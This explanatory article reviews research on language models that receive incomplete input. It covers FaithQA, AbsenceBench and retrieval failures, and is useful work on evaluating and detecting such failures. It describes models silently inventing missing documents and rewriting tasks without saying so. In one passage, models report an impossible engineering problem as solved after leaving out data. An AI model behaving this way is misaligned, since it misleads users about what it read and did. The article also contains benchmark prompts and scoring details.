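# How language models rewrite a task when part of the input is missing, and how to test whether they report the gap

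## Requests that refer to material the model never received

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text. People use it to answer questions, write code and work on documents, for example to summarise a report or compare two contracts. Sometimes a request reaches the model without the document. Missing input is material, such as an article or file, that a request refers to and needs but the model does not receive.

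*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) introduced FaithQA, a set of test requests, some of which deliberately omit a needed document. One request asks how Article 1 contradicts Article 2 and how Article 3 supports Article 1, but includes only the texts of Articles 1 and 2. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, summarised both articles, invented a summary of Article 3, and concluded that the invented arguments supported Article 1.

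### Possible responses

GPT-4o could have replied in other ways. Suppose Article 1 is a report that a city's congestion charge cut traffic, and Article 2 is a report that traffic stayed the same. The replies in this table are made up.

| Response | What the model does | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Tells the user that a needed input is absent, and asks for it or declines the part that depends on it | "Your message has no text under Article 3. Could you paste it again?" |
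| Partial answer with the gap stated | Answers what the available material supports and flags the rest | "Articles 1 and 2 disagree on whether traffic fell after the charge. I can't say how Article 3 bears on this, because its text is missing." |
| Task rewriting | Answers a different, usually easier, request that the available material can support, without saying so | "The articles disagree on whether traffic fell. Article 1 makes the stronger case, since it covers a full year." |
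| Silent invention | Makes up the missing material and treats it as if the user had supplied it | "Article 3 supports Article 1: its survey of bus companies found faster journeys once the charge began." |
| Declared invention | Makes up the missing material while telling the user that it is hypothetical | "Article 3 isn't included, so I'll assume it is a survey that found faster bus journeys. On that assumption, it supports Article 1." |

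Answering in part and stating the gap is one way to flag it, but opinions differ on whether that is good enough. Hao and colleagues hold that the ideal response notices the missing article and then either asks about it or refuses, without attempting the analysis. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, instead scores each part of a question separately. In his example, a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether a certain grade average is enough, but the assistant's reference material covers only the first two. Refusing the whole question would deprive the student of two answers that the material supports. Mohammadi's standard seems better when the parts of a request are independent. However, it gives full marks for withholding even to a model that skips the uncovered part without saying so, which leaves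 the student unaware that anything was missing.

Task rewriting is harder to spot than invention. In another FaithQA example, GPT-4o was asked to judge how well a response answered a query, with an article for reference, but the query was missing. GPT-4o instead judged the response as a summary of the article, saying that it captured the main points and summarised them clearly. It also referred to "the query" as though there were one, so rewriting and invention can occur in the same answer.

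Newer models have made a similar substitution when they had all the input but the problem had no solution as stated. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) includes runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 left out one piece of the given data and returned the solution to the resulting problem.

Hao and colleagues found that models sometimes say an article is hypothetical before using it. This lets the reader discount what follows, but it does not answer the request. Mohammadi's scoring rules are strict about such hedges and count it as a claim when a model says it does not know and then offers what is "usually" the case.

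### Tokens, context length and retrieval

When a model replies, it can draw on what it learned in training, which is stored in its numerical parameters, and on the text of its current input. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are usually short, common words or pieces of rarer ones. It typically holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the latest question. Context length is the number of tokens in the input.

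Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at once. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the limit for that model, released in February 2026, was one million tokens in a test version. That is about 750,000 English words, by the usual rule of thumb that four tokens make about three words.

A company's archive can be far larger than this, and long inputs are expensive, so many applications pass the model only selected excerpts. The common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering from documents that a search step has placed in the model's input. It has four steps:

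1. Software splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, and stores them in an index.
2. When a question arrives, a search program scores the stored passages for their resemblance to it, by shared words or by comparing lists of numbers that stand for meaning, and picks the passages with the highest scores.
3. The application inserts those passages into the input beside the question, often with an instruction to answer from them alone.
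4. The model writes an answer.

The search program ranks passages, and one always comes top whether or not it contains the answer, so a failed search seldom returns nothing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) used a typical setup in which the model receives five passages with each question and must either answer or abstain, which means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the material does not support one. Some of the passages were decoys that the search program had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. A model that lacks the passage it needs will usually have similar text in its input, which is on the right subject but does not help it answer the question.

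### Where material goes missing

In the simplest case, material is missing because the user forgot to include it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a public report on the model's tests) describes a test of this with 500 incomplete prompts. Some contained an unfilled template placeholder. Others named a missing attachment or referred to an earlier conversation that had never happened. Anthropic thinks an honest model should acknowledge the gap and ask for what is missing. Mythos Preview made things up less often than the other models in the comparison. Its lead over one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, is inflated because Anthropic chose prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to fail.

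Even if the user attaches the file, the model may not receive all of its content, because models mostly work from text that another program has extracted. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) found 12 kinds of location in Office documents where at least one widely used extractor drops content that a person can see.

An application may cut its input to fit a length limit, so that the end of a long report or the oldest part of a conversation never reaches the model. Splitting documents for RAG can lose smaller pieces in a similar way, when a boundary falls in the middle of the relevant explanation. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a set of tests for models in RAG systems, includes incomplete passages of this kind. Most models correctly abstained on them, but they often made up an answer when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge could supply one.

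Finally, the search can miss the passage the model needs. The user's wording may differ from the document's, or the passage may rank sixth when there is room for only five. According to *CLADE* (2026), a study of how models answer from deficient evidence, retrieval failures are a common weakness of RAG.

How much we can fairly expect of a model depends on what trace the missing material leaves in the input. Any careful reader can point to an empty heading or a mention of a missing attachment. A text that stops mid-sentence gives a weaker hint. If the software that extracts a file's text drops a text box, it may leave no trace, and then even a perfect reader of the input could not report the loss. A failed search falls between these cases because the model can tell that the passages it received do not answer the question, but not that the archive contains a better one.

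### Absent facts and absent documents

Discussions of this failure often conflate three questions: whether the fact is in the document, whether the document is in the input, and whether the model can state the fact from training alone, without the document. Any of these can be true without the others.

In one of Mohammadi's cases, the input includes the document, but the document lacks a fact the user asks for. The user asks whether visa applicants must pay Britain's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. The reference text states that applicants pay the surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but it doesn't state what the payment buys. It therefore doesn't support the tempting conclusion that healthcare is free for the whole family. The right reply is that the material doesn't cover whether healthcare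 is free.

Replying that the document lacks the answer would mislead a user whose document was never loaded. Suppose a user asks about the termination clause in a contract and the application has loaded a different contract. "The document contains no termination clause" is then true of the loaded contract, but the user may well take it to be true of their own. *Cartridges++* (2026) tested a similar situation by pairing each loaded document with 50 questions about unrelated documents from the same field, under a prompt that never mentioned abstaining. Abstention ranged from 36% to 98% across ordinary arrangements, including one with the full document in the input and one with no document at all. It was at most 10% with Cartridges, a technique that compresses a document into a compact memory. In part of the experiment, a reply counted as abstention even if it only stated that the document lacked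 the answer. That is the right test of whether the model guessed, but it doesn't show whether a user would have learned that the wrong document was loaded.

A model may have learned a fact in training that is missing from its input. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) includes a question about which team the American football player Kaepernick played for. With no passages in its input, the model correctly answered "San Francisco 49ers". When it was given passages from a search that had missed the fact and told to answer only from them, it replied that it did not have enough information. Across all questions, it was right 83.7% of the time with no passages. Given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. The two conditions had to use different instructions, so the passages alone do not explain the drop. Still, the model had many of these facts available from training and followed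 the instruction not to use them.

Without an instruction to report gaps, models tend to fill them with unsupported claims. Mohammadi gave reference material to Claude Haiku 4.5 and to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, without saying how to use it. Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama on 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say so where it did not cover a part, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The study is small, with 30 cases and two models, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Mohammadi counts an added claim as a failure even when it is true, because the reader cannot tell which sentences came from the source.

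That rule is open to dispute for questions about the world, because a user who wants to know Kaepernick's team may not care where the answer comes from. It is much harder to dispute for the request about three articles. The request doesn't identify Article 3 even by title, so a model can't work out from general knowledge what the article argues, and whatever it writes about the article is a guess.

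### Why fact-checking can miss the failure

Ordinary fact-checking breaks an answer into separate statements and compares each with a reliable source such as Wikipedia. It works on what Anthropic calls factual hallucinations, which are made-up facts about the world. Anthropic distinguishes these from input hallucinations, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines as material misrepresentations of files, the output of software tools or what the user wrote earlier. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produces significantly fewer input hallucinations than its earlier models.

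Fact-checking a response can miss that the model never received part of the material. If a model receives two articles out of three and compares those two correctly, every sentence of the comparison will pass. A response can also pass if the model invents the contents of the missing article without saying so. Suppose it writes that, according to Article 3, bus journeys became faster after a congestion charge. That may be true of several cities, and a checker that looks it up will find support for it. The false part is the attribution to Article 3, which the checker can't test against an encyclopedia.

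Hao and colleagues measured how often factually accurate answers fail a request in this way, though their requests had nothing missing. They asked models for lists that had to meet several conditions. When asked for festivals celebrated only in England, GPT-4o included Midsummer and remarked that it is widely celebrated in Scandinavia and the Baltic states. The remark is accurate, but it shows that Midsummer doesn't meet the condition. Among the answers that broke at least one condition, 14% to 98% were factually accurate, depending on the model and the topic. These are not rates for missing input, but they show how many answers can pass a fact-check without meeting the request.

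Comparing the answer with the supplied documents exposes the invented Article 3, since no supplied text matches it. It does not expose task rewriting, because a rewritten answer stays within the documents that did arrive. To detect rewriting, a checker has to compare the answer with each intent constraint in turn. An intent constraint is a single requirement that a request places on the answer. The request about the three articles has at least two, which are to explain the contradiction with Article 2 and to explain the support from Article 3. The rewritten answer in the table fails the second. The silent invention appears to meet both, and a checker can detect it only by looking at the input and finding nothing under Article 3.

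## Removing one input from a request: the FaithQA experiment

FaithQA contains 20,068 queries. In 5,000 of them, the model has everything it needs and must meet several conditions at once, for example by naming explorers who satisfy a list of criteria or by writing a poem to strict rules. The other 15,068 each depend on several pieces of supplied text, and Hao and colleagues removed one piece from each of these queries to see whether a model would point out the gap or carry on as if the text were there. They presented the work in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

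### From 200 news reports to 15,068 queries

Hao and colleagues started from 200 reports on public news sites such as The Guardian, MIT News and Medical News Today, 50 each on culture, health, history and technology. They created two kinds of task by writing prompts by hand and combining each prompt with reports on a single topic, to imitate RAG.

In Response Evaluation (3,210 queries), the model has to judge how well a response answers a query in light of an article, but one of these three inputs, picked at random, is missing. Content Analysis (11,858 queries) involves three articles, one of which is missing. Half of the Content Analysis queries are about relationships between the articles, such as how one contradicts another and supports a third, and the other half are requests for a summary and comparison.

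These totals overstate the variety in the data. Each half of Content Analysis has 5,929 queries with three articles per query, so each of the 200 articles appears an average of about 89 times per half. The two halves also have the same number of queries on each topic and probably use the same sets of articles.

To limit costs, Hao and colleagues tested the models on random samples of 150 questions per category, not on all the queries. With a sample of that size, a measured rate of 9% is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 15%.

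### The formal definition

Hao and colleagues use the term "intent hallucination" for an answer that departs from what the user asked, and they define it through intent constraints. Write q for the request and C(q) for the full set of constraints that it places on the answer. The set has three parts: mandatory constraints, such as the subject and the action; important ones, such as quantities; and optional ones. If P(answer | q) is the probability that the model gives a particular answer to q, then the ideal is

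P(answer | q) = P(answer | C(q)).

In words, the answer should depend on the request only through its constraints. Intent hallucination occurs when the model instead draws its answer from

P(answer | Ĉ(q)),

where Ĉ(q) is an altered set, in which a constraint has disappeared or a different one has taken its place.

The request about three articles requires the model to explain the contradiction and the support, and to base both explanations on the articles' texts. Without Article 3, no answer can meet all of these constraints. The model can still produce an answer if it drops the constraint about Article 3, which is task rewriting, or if it writes its own text for Article 3, which is invention, silent or declared.

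This definition is useful for sorting failures, but it explains less than one might expect from the notation. Readers can only infer Ĉ(q) from the answer, and almost any answer satisfies some set of constraints. So we cannot use the definition to determine whether the model missed the gap or noticed it and answered anyway.

The definition also does not cover requests with missing input. Hao and colleagues' procedure for extracting C(q) first checks that all the necessary material is present, and stops to request whatever is missing. A request with a missing article therefore has no C(q) until the user supplies the article. When they describe the tasks, Hao and colleagues add a rule that the model should flag the gap, but this rule does not follow from the equation.

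### Two answers from GPT-4o

Hao and colleagues print GPT-4o's answers to the two requests described earlier, one with a missing article and one with a missing query. In the answer to the first, GPT-4o restates the request as its plan, then gives a bulleted summary of each of the three articles. The summary of Article 3 has the same form as the other two, even though the request didn't include the text of Article 3.

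The wording of the request made this easy, because asking *how* Article 3 supports Article 1 assumes that it does. The user had already supplied a conclusion about the missing article, so GPT-4o only had to fill in reasons for it.

Where the query was missing, GPT-4o begins by writing that the response "addresses the query" by summarising key points. It then announces an evaluation of how well the response answers the query, which is still the user's task. The standard changes only in the verdict, where GPT-4o judges how well the response summarises the article. A user who skimmed the opening and the overall verdict would see the right task and a favourable result. Hao and colleagues found that models often made this substitution in Response Evaluation, but they do not give a rate.

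The printed answers are abridged, with placeholders such as "(concepts)" and "(invented summary)" replacing the content. A reader therefore cannot tell whether GPT-4o attributed a specific finding to Article 3 or only gave a vague summary, a difference that affects how easily the answer would mislead a user.

Hao and colleagues also do not clearly state whether the real prompts kept the heading of the missing article. The printed prompt has the heading "Article 3:" followed by "Missing Content", their shorthand for text that they removed. An empty heading would make the gap conspicuous. Without it, the model would have had to notice that the request mentions three articles but only two follow. A careful reader could find the gap in either version, though not equally easily, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between them.

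### How often the models flagged the gap

The Perfect rate is the share of answers that meet every intent constraint. On these tasks, Hao and colleagues treat an answer as ideal if it flags the missing input, so the Perfect rate should show how often a model does this. These are the rates for the seven models they tested.

| Model | Response Evaluation | Content Analysis, relationships | Content Analysis, summary |
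|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 22% | 11% |

The best result is 29% and the worst is 4%. On questions that asked for lists of facts with nothing missing, the same models scored between 20% and 57%. Most of them did much worse with a missing input than with a long list of conditions, although Mistral 7B did better with missing inputs than on stories and poems.

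All seven models did worst on summaries. A likely reason is that a model can do most of the task with the two texts it still has out of three. The results on Constraint Score, an automatic measure that gives partial credit for each constraint met, fit this explanation, since all seven models scored higher on summaries than on the other two tasks. A summary that earns partial credit can still give the user a false idea of what the model read.

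The scoring limits what can be concluded from the rates. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own. The check against human graders used 1,000 answers to requests with nothing missing, so it does not measure how reliably GPT-4o recognises a properly flagged gap. Every request in these tasks also lacks something, so a model that always asked for more material would score 100%.

### Which part was missing

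Hao and colleagues also break the flagging rate down by topic and by which input they removed. They label this table Content Analysis, but its columns are for a missing query, response or article, which are the three inputs of Response Evaluation. A neighbouring table, labelled Response Evaluation, counts how often models invented a third article. The two labels appear to be swapped.

The table below averages the breakdown over the four topics and sets it beside the main result for Response Evaluation.

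| Model | Query missing | Response missing | Article missing | Average of the three | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 45% | 20% | 25% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 20% | 17% | 19% | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% | 10% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 23% | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 48% | 10% | 29% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 57% | 15% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 7% | 0% | 2% | 23% |

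Six of the seven models flagged a missing response more often than a missing query or article. One possible explanation is that models tend to rewrite the task when the remaining parts allow a similar one, and flag the gap otherwise. Without the query, a model can still compare the response with the article, as GPT-4o did. Without the article, it can judge whether the response seems to answer the query and rely on general knowledge for the rest. Without a response, it has nothing to evaluate. The breakdown fits this explanation but was not designed to test it, and a missing response is also a more obvious gap in a request to evaluate one.

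Every value in the breakdown is a rounded multiple of one fifteenth, which implies that each combination of model, topic and missing part had only 15 answers. GPT-4o's 45% is therefore 27 answers out of 60, its 20% is 12 and its 10% is 6. The difference between a missing response and a missing query is too large to put down to chance, but the difference between a missing article and a missing query could be chance. Results for a single topic mean very little. For example, GPT-4o flagged a missing response in 2 of 15 cases on culture and 10 of 15 on history.

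The mismatch between the last two columns of the table is harder to excuse. They should roughly agree, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two Llama models they do. But for GPT-4o the breakdown gives 25% and the main result 9%, and for Mistral 7B the breakdown gives 2% and the main result 23%. Sampling error can't account for this. The breakdown implies 45 flags among 180 GPT-4o answers, but if the true rate were 9%, we would expect about 16. The stated sample is also 150 answers, not 180. Hao and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

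Flagging rates are low in both the main results and the breakdown, with no model flagging more than a third of the gaps in Response Evaluation. But the models rank differently in the two. Mistral 7B comes second of seven in the main results and last in the breakdown, so it would be unwise to cite FaithQA as evidence that one of these models is better than another at flagging missing input.

### How often the models invented an article

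For Content Analysis, Hao and colleagues classify the answers on culture, health and technology as Invent (the model made up a third article), Count or other. GPT-4o made up a third article in 83% of the answers on culture, 95% on health and 81% on technology, an average of 86%. The other models average between 85% and 89%, except for Mistral 7B, at 67%.

Hao and colleagues define "Count" as the model failing to state clearly that it has only two articles. This seems inconsistent with their decision to treat these answers as following the prompt and leave them out of the hallucination rate. The average Count rate ranges from 6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 23% for Mistral 7B. For six of the seven models, it is within three percentage points of the Perfect rate for the relationship task. GPT-4o, for example, has 11% for Count and 12% for Perfect, and Mistral 7B has 23% and 22%. The exception is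 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 6% and 15%.

The match suggests that Count may contain the answers that the main results treat as perfect. If so, the definition may contain an error, and Count may really mean that the model *did* mention having only two articles. Or the definition may be correct, in which case some "perfect" answers used only two articles without clearly telling the user, and the true flagging rate is lower than the published one.

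A third possibility is that the three categories cover only failed answers and the match is a coincidence. The Invent figure would then be a percentage of failures, so GPT-4o would have invented an article in about 76% of all answers, not 86%. Even then, these models usually made up an article when one of the three was missing.

Hao and colleagues saw both silent and declared inventions but counted them together, so the categories don't show how many were silent. An 86% rate would be a much less serious problem if most of the inventions were declared. Declared inventions are also the clearest sign in FaithQA that a model can detect a gap and still go ahead.

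### The age of the results

All seven models date from 2024, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Hao and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, citing the cost and the recent release of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. No one seems to have published a rerun of the missing-input tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. FaithQA is therefore evidence of how common the failure was in 2024, and its rates may not hold for current systems.

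Anthropic's more recent test of Claude Mythos Preview on incomplete prompts is similar to FaithQA. Mohammadi's pilot, also more recent, is less similar because the reference material was present and only some of the facts were missing from it. Unlike FaithQA, though, the pilot shows how often a model made unsupported claims when there was no gap to fill, because each question had both covered and uncovered parts. Without the instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made such claims on about a quarter of the covered parts, compared with 71% of the uncovered ones. Most of the 71% therefore seems to be a response to the gap rather than just a general habit of adding things.

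In that pilot, too, Haiku's rate on uncovered parts varied widely by subject, from 40% for questions about family rights to 97% for questions about job automation. Rerunning FaithQA on a current model could likewise give quite different results with another set of articles, and 50 reports on each of four topics is a narrow sample for estimating a general rate.

### Question redirection in scholarly question answering

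The gaps in FaithQA are deliberate. In ordinary use, models also sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked, and the cause is harder to identify. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to assess answers about their own papers. The answers came from a RAG system built on Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral. For each question, the system retrieved up to 60 relevant sentences from the papers and passed them to the model.

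One of the 20 error patterns they identified is question redirection, in which the system creates and answers a different question. They distinguish this from misinterpreting a question, where the system attempts the user's question but misunderstands part of it. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received an account of their properties and applications. The scientist commented, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." Another asked about the results of an experiment and received an accurate statement of the design goals. Both answers would pass a fact-check and a comparison with the source paper.

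Martin-Boyle and colleagues tried out their list of errors with ten scientists, each of whom wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. The scientists first commented freely on the answers, then worked through a checklist that included whether the system had answered the question they asked. In the free comments, eight scientists mentioned misinterpretation and one mentioned redirection. With the checklist, two reported redirection. Redirection may have been less common, or it may be hard to spot, even for the paper's author. The study had only ten participants and counted people rather than answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

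Some of the redirection in this study may have resulted from missing input, although nobody removed any. The scientist who received design goals in place of results also found an answer with the false statement that a paper did not provide certain numerical results, which were in a table on page 8. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the search step could not fully read the tables. If the results never reached the model, then describing the design goals was task rewriting of the kind seen in FaithQA. Checking this would require comparing each redirected answer with the sentences the search returned, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues do not report doing.

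The same uncertainty affects answers that report a gap when the paper has none. When one scientist asked what type of microphone architecture a paper had developed, the system replied that the material did not explicitly state it, although explaining that architecture was the paper's whole purpose. The scientist considered this a false alarm, but if the search had missed the relevant sentences, the model had described its input correctly and the search was at fault.

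The system's instructions told the model to check that both the question and the retrieved sentences were present, to return an error message if either was missing, and to state the limitation if the sentences were not sufficient for a full answer. The request for an account of how diffractive optics are made would have passed the check for presence, because the model had a question and a set of sentences about diffractive optics. The model could still have caught the problem by judging whether those sentences were sufficient, as instructed, or by following another instruction to check that its final answer directly addressed the question.

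## Why a gap is hard for a language model to detect

When GPT-4o summarised an Article 3 it had never received, it may have overlooked the gap or noticed it and answered anyway. FaithQA can't distinguish these causes because its requests don't include a question about whether anything is missing. Researchers can study detection on its own by telling a model that some text may be missing and asking what is missing. Even with that prompt, models from early 2025 often failed to identify the missing text.

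### Attention and the missing key

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of a text. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers:

- a query, which represents the information that would be useful at this point in the text
- a key, which represents the kind of information this token can offer
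- a value, which is the information itself

To process a token, the model compares its query with the keys of all the tokens up to and including that one. It can't use later tokens. Each comparison gives a score, and the model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all these tokens

It then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results. In "Ana took the cake from the oven and ate it", the query for "it" might closely match the key for "cake", so information about the cake would get most of the weight. A large model does this many times in parallel, in each of dozens of layers.

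Every term in these sums belongs to a token that is present. If someone deletes a line from a poem, the lines on either side become adjacent and nothing marks where the deleted line was. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models struggle to notice omissions because a gap, unlike an added line, has no keys for a query to match.

### The AbsenceBench test

In AbsenceBench, the model receives an original document followed by a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. For poems, the model is told that a student is reciting from memory and may have skipped some lines. A short program could solve the test by comparing the two texts.

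There are 4,302 examples, with an average context length of about 5,000 tokens. They come from three domains:

- **Poems** of 100 to 1,000 lines.
- **Number sequences**, such as 117, 121, 125, in ascending, descending or random order. Fu and colleagues generated 1,200 of these.
- **Pull requests** from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and the model sees it as a list of added and deleted lines with some unchanged lines around them. Fu and colleagues removed only changed lines that appeared once in the list.

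The score is the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the lines in the model's answer that really are missing. Recall is the share of the missing lines that the model lists. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a 100-line poem has lost 10 lines, and the model lists 8 lines as missing, of which 6 are correct. Its precision is 6/8 (75%), its recall is 6/10 (60%), and its F1 score is 67%. AbsenceBench uses micro F1, which adds up the correct and incorrect lines across all documents before computing the score, so documents with many missing lines count for more.

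Recall alone would be easy to game, since a model that copied out the whole original would list every missing line. But its precision would be only 10%, which gives an F1 score of 18%.

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, two of them both with and without reasoning. These are some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
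| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Mixtral 8x7B is the model behind the scholarly question-answering system that Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied. It gets a perfect score on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find an out-of-place sentence in a long text. But at the same context length, it would have scored higher at detecting gaps in poems if it had simply copied out each poem in full.

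### Scores of newer models

The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place in June 2026, only because nobody had added newer models. Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) report the most recent full set of scores in *Croissant Tasks*, a study of whether an AI agent could rerun published tests from a description. They ran AbsenceBench on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, which scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on pull requests, an average of 81.1%.

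Claude Sonnet 4's pull request score was low because it listed lines that were still there, not because it failed to detect gaps. It listed 99.9% of the missing lines, but its lists averaged about 13 lines per example when fewer than 4 were missing, so its precision was only 29%. A more general prompt, without the advice to consider only changed lines, doubled the length of its lists and lowered its F1 score to 23.4%.

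In a first run, the model often stopped following the instructions on long inputs, and its F1 score over all three domains combined was 71.3%. The score rose to 96.1% after Benjelloun and colleagues used smaller batches, checked automatically that each batch was complete and in order, and repeated some batches. A user who pastes in two long documents once may well get a result closer to the first run's.

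In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a variant of the test on later models. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 contracts, pull requests and sets of maths problems with 10% of the lines removed. They present the scores as graphs and describe detection of missing lines as still far from perfect. GPT-5.2 did best in most settings. Much stronger models have come out since, but scores for them don't seem to be available.

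### Added lines and deleted lines

If the missing key is the problem, models should find added lines much more easily than deleted ones. Fu and colleagues tested this with three models by inserting lines about Harry Potter characters into the copies at the same rate as their earlier deletions. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Model | Lines deleted, poems | Lines deleted, pull requests | Lines added, poems | Lines added, pull requests |
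|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 35.7 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 31.3 | 99.5 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 29.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |

The average difference is 57 percentage points, but the prompt told the models that the added lines were about Harry Potter. A model could therefore pick them out by topic without comparing the documents, which it could not do with deleted lines.

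Tong and colleagues ran a fairer version. They added invented contract clauses, code changes and maths problems of typical length, and didn't describe them in the prompt. In pull requests, all three models still found nearly all of the added lines but did much worse at finding deleted ones. A hint in the prompt can't explain this difference, but an invented line may still look out of place, for example if it refers to a part of the program that the rest of the pull request doesn't touch.

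It is less clear that the contrast supports the explanation about keys. In AbsenceBench, a missing line does have keys, because its text appears in the original. Putting the shortened poem first and the full poem second would also turn the task into finding added lines, and the correct answer would be the same list.

The order of the documents might explain the difference instead. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. If the original comes first, the model can check a line added to the copy against the whole original as soon as it reaches that line. When it processes a line in the original, it can't yet check whether the copy includes it. It can only detect an omission later, when two lines that weren't adjacent in the original appear next to each other in the copy. Fu and colleagues always put the original first, so their results can't separate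 an effect of order from an effect of deletion.

Another of their results suggests that the position of the instructions matters. Moving the instructions from before the documents to after them lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a set of poems from 78.8% to 66.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 48.7% to 36.6%, though the gaps were the same in both versions. A plausible reason is that a model given the task first can compare the documents as it processes them.

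### Marking the gap

To give the model something to attend to in the gap, Fu and colleagues also replaced each deleted line with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. The words raised Llama 4 Maverick's average from 40.2% to 62.1%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9% to 83.3%. The underscores helped less, raising Llama 4 Maverick's average to 54.5%.

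This is the best evidence for the hypothesis in the paper, but besides supplying a key, a marker also shows how many lines are missing and where. The model can find the line before the marker in the original and copy the next one, without comparing the documents line by line. A marker would therefore help even if the difficulty were comparing long texts. A better control would put identical markers between all the lines, so that every gap had a key but the markers didn't show how many lines were missing or where.

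Labelling every gap reduced GPT-4.1 mini's shortfall from a perfect score by about a quarter, Llama 4 Maverick's by just over a third and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by half. Most of the two weaker models' errors persisted despite the labels, so they must have some other cause. Labelling is also not a practical remedy, because anyone who could insert the label would already know where the gap was, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out in a study of omissions in clinical notes.

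### Fewer deletions and more reasoning

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of deleted lines from almost none to half. Models scored lower when fewer lines were missing, especially on poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suggest that the cause is in how the model writes its answer. When many lines are missing, several are often consecutive, so the model can copy out a whole run before it has to find the next gap.

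The way F1 is calculated could be a simpler explanation for why scores rise with the number of deletions. Suppose a model always finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists 5% of the lines that are still there. If a 200-line poem has lost 20 lines, the model lists 16 of them and 9 wrong ones, for an F1 score of 71%. If the poem has lost 100 lines, it lists 80 of them and 5 wrong ones, and scores 86%, although it is equally good at judging each line in both cases. We should therefore expect some rise in F1, and the result is little evidence about attention unless we also know the precision and recall.

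Reasoning helped a little. Fu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without it, and report a relative improvement of 7.9%. In percentage points, the gain was 7.6 for Gemini and 2.7 for Claude, or about 5 on average, though Claude's score on poems fell slightly. Reasoning used about 8,000 extra tokens per example, nearly three times the length of the average original document. Fu and colleagues think the models may have been reconstructing the document as they reasoned.

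Reasoning could help if the difficulty is that gaps lack keys, because a model that writes "line 12 is not in the copy" has created tokens that it can attend to later. It could equally help if the difficulty is comparing two long texts, because the model can go through them line by line. In tests by Tong and colleagues, reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash, and sometimes made Gemini's results worse.

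### Matching and copying as rival explanations

To do well on AbsenceBench, a model has to match the lines of the original with those in the copy and then reproduce the missing lines exactly. A model could fail at either step even if it had no special difficulty detecting gaps.

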